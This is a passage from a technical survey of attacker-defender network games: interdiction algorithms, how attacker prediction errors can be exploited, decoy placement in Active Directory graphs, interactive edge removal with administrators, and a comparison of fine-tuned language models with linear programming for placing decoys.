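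When the attacker makes mistakes, the defender's average reward is a ratio of two sums over all routes. Both algorithms start with a trial value λ for this ratio and check whether any plan makes the sum over routes of (R(r) − λ)·e^(U(r)/μ) at least zero, where R(r) is the defender's reward on route r. They raise λ if such a plan exists and lower it otherwise.

The DynP algorithm computes these sums without listing the routes. It works back from the destination, like a shortest-path method that adds up the options at each node instead of taking the best one. In the small network with μ = 1, the totals are 0.8 at M, 0.7 at N, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.28 at E1 and 0.63 at E2. The last two add up to 1.91, the sum of the three success rates. DynP then improves the plan in small steps and may stop at one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

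The other algorithm, LiSD, samples some routes, approximates the exponential curve with short straight segments, and solves a mixed-integer program. With enough routes and segments, its answer to each guess is within any chosen error of the best, with any chosen probability below 1. By the paper's formula, halving the permitted error takes four times as many routes and eight times as many segments, though 90 routes and 20 segments were enough in practice.

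DynP's approach has a guarantee only if the attacker seldom passes more than one guarded node. The defender can then solve a simpler problem that ignores routes through two or more guarded nodes. If those routes carry at most 5% of the weight by both of Mai and colleagues' measures, the resulting plan gives the defender at least 90.7% of the best possible reward, minus 9.3% of the combined rewards at all the guarded nodes. With many guarded nodes, the subtracted amount can make the guarantee useless.

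On random networks of 20 to 100 nodes, LiSD found the best plan in 45% to 65% of cases, more often than DynP or a simple sampling method. At 100 nodes, LiSD took 1.8 minutes and DynP took 15, although LiSD used several processor cores. Mai and colleagues compared only ways of solving their own model, so the tests don't show how much a defender gains by allowing for the attacker's mistakes.

### An attacker who has to predict the costs

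Attackers can also choose badly because they misjudge the network. In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's August 2026 game, the attacker predicts the ordinary cost of every edge from indirect clues, using a model trained on past cases. The defender knows the true costs and the attacker's model, and can place blocks that steer the attacker onto a higher-cost route than necessary.

The evader can train a model either to predict travel times accurately or to pick fast routes. Training it to pick fast routes often works better in ordinary planning, but it can fail when a defender adds delays. Suppose route 1 takes 2w longer than route 2, where w is a value the evader can observe. A model that predicts a difference of 1.2w still picks the faster route every time, so this training doesn't correct its error. Now let w be 2 and let the defender add a delay of 3 to route 2. Route 2 was faster by 4 and is still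 faster by 1. But the model predicted that it was faster by only 2.4, so the evader wrongly switches to route 1.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh correct this by adding blocks to the training cases, so that the size of the difference matters as well as its sign. Random blocks take little computation to generate. Worst-case blocks require solving an NP-hard interdiction problem for each case, but they may help more in large networks, where random blocks rarely hit the edges that matter.

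The evader's excess cost is the percentage by which its route cost more than the route of someone who knew the true costs. On a five-by-five grid with five blocks and costs that were hard to predict, the excess was about 13 percentage points higher after training the model to find low-cost routes than after training it to predict costs accurately. Including random blocks in training brought the excess 3 points below that of the accuracy-trained model, and including worst-case blocks brought it 6 points below. On the Anaheim road network, which has 914 edges, worst-case blocks lowered the excess by about 150 points compared with training for accuracy when costs were hardest to predict. When costs were slightly easier to predict, training for accuracy gave a lower excess than every other method. Each setting had only five runs.

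### Decoys

A honeypot, or decoy, is a fake or specially monitored account or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. Quang Huy Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, studies where to put b decoys when some attackers recognise them and others don't. An attack fails if the attacker enters a decoy.

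Uninformed attackers pick at random among the routes with the fewest hops. Informed attackers go around the decoys, so the defender can stop them only by closing every route from their entry node. Let φ be the share of informed attackers. For entry node i, let y(i) be the number of shortest routes, c(i) the number of those without a decoy, and R(i) 1 if any decoy-free route remains and 0 if not. The defender minimises

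sum over entry nodes i of [ φ·R(i) + (1 − φ)·c(i)/y(i) ].

The two kinds of attacker can call for different decoys. Suppose there are five entry nodes. Four of them have ten shortest routes each, nine of which run through a node P. The fifth has a single route, through a node Q. With one decoy, the average success rates are:

| Decoy | Uninformed attackers | Informed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| on P | 0.28 | 1 |
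| on Q | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The decoy is best placed on P unless more than about 72% of attackers are informed. Closing nine of ten equally good routes is useless against an attacker who sees the blocks, but here it catches nine in ten of the uninformed attackers who enter through those four nodes. A hidden decoy in a fixed place therefore has some of the advantage of random blocking.

Ngo proves that placing decoys optimally against uninformed attackers is NP-hard even when no shortest route has more than seven hops. Against informed attackers, the clique argument that Guo and colleagues used for blocked edges also works for decoys, so there is probably no fixed-parameter algorithm in the budget alone. Ngo solves the combined problem with a mixed-integer program that counts the decoy-free routes from each node by adding up the counts at the next nodes, and sets the count to zero at a decoy.

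### A network that changes

HasSession edges appear and disappear as people log in and out, so the graph of a Windows network changes from hour to hour. In an example from Ngo, the Domain Admin uses one computer regularly and another only when needed. A single scan will usually show only the session on the regular computer, but an intruder can wait for a session on the other.

Ngo takes many snapshots and chooses the decoys that minimize the attacker's average success rate across them. A single program covering every snapshot is slow to solve, so Ngo solves each snapshot separately, groups those with similar solutions, and runs the joint program on one representative from each group. Ngo reports results close to a lower bound on the best possible average.

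The average success rate understates the danger from an attacker who can wait. If the second computer's session appears in two of ten snapshots and no decoy guards it, the average may be 0.2, but a patient attacker will eventually get through. In another model, Ngo therefore assigns times to the edges, and the attacker keeps control of each node until the next edge appears. The defender must put a decoy on every route and maximises the response time, measured from the attacker's first contact with a decoy to the capture of the Domain Admin account. If the attacker touches a decoy at 9 a.m. and the session needed for the last step appears at 5 p.m., the defender has eight hours to react.

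### Administrators who refuse

In the models so far, the set of blockable edges is given in advance. In practice, administrators have to approve each change, which is why Heat-ray learned from their past decisions. The limited-query graph connectivity test, a 2024 model by Guo and colleagues, instead has a program ask the administrator about one edge at a time, and the administrator either agrees to remove it or insists on keeping it. The program stops when the removed edges form a cut, or when the kept edges contain a route, so no cut is possible. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

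Suppose the administrator of the small network agrees to remove each edge with probability ½. An edge the administrator keeps has the same effect as an edge the retrying attacker gets across, so the chance that no cut is possible is again 17/32. The best first question is about N→T. If the program always asks the best next question, it needs 2.7 questions on average instead of five.

Ngo objects that this model may leave a route open and that asking edge by edge doesn't scale to large networks. In Ngo's adaptive path removal, the program shows the administrator a whole attack route, and the administrator picks one of its edges to remove. In the small network, the first answer closes the route through M. The program then shows E2→N→T. Removing N→T closes all the remaining routes; otherwise, a third question is needed to close E1→N→T. If both choices are equally likely, the program asks 2.5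 questions on average. Given enough questions, this method closes every route, provided the administrator can spare at least one edge on each.

Finding the best order of questions is #P-hard in both models. Ngo's best method for larger networks is a restricted version of dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning did somewhat worse, but it runs quickly once trained. In another model, the program applies each answer to all edges with the same features, as Heat-ray's cost formula did, so one decision about a type of access right covers many edges.

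### Language models as defenders

When the network keeps changing, the defender has to solve the game again each time. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (November 2026), Sayed, Rahman and colleagues tested whether language models could find the defender's strategy without that calculation. The defender hides one decoy on a random edge of a network with 8 to 25 nodes, and then a machine leaves the network. The model reads a description of the new network and must give the probability of placing the decoy on each edge. A linear program supplies the exact answers for training and scoring.

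The score is the exploitability gap, which is how much worse the defender does against the best possible attacker than with the exact plan. Reaching a target is worth hundreds of points. The table covers 1,524 test cases:

| Method | Average gap | Gap when the lost machine was on an attack route | Valid answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 9 | 7 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 72% | 2.80 |
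| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 72% | 2.07 |
| Same probability for every edge | 480 | 451 | 100% | almost 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511 | 531 | 57% | 1.31 |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned | 522 | 585 | 31% | 2.23 |
| Decoy on the most central edges | 636 | 563 | 100% | almost 0 |

The linear program did better than any language model and was more than ten times faster. Its small gap comes from rounding in the solver. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on solved examples, helped all six models that received it, and all of them except Phi-3-mini beat equal probabilities. Phi-3-mini also did slightly worse than two of the commercial models without fine-tuning, although Sayed and colleagues say that fine-tuned models beat all of those. The commercial models were cheap versions, not the strongest available.

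Most of the improvement came from the easier cases, where the lost machine was not on any attack route. When it was on one, the best fine-tuned model did hardly better than assigning equal probabilities. Many answers were also not valid probability distributions, and Sayed and colleagues scored them without repair.

Sayed and colleagues tested only one decoy, on networks small enough to solve the linear program in a tenth of a second. They argue that language models will have the advantage with more decoys, because the linear program lists every possible combination. The double-oracle method avoids listing the combinations, but it could still take about two hours on the map of Mumbai, so a faster approximation could be useful when the network changes every few minutes.
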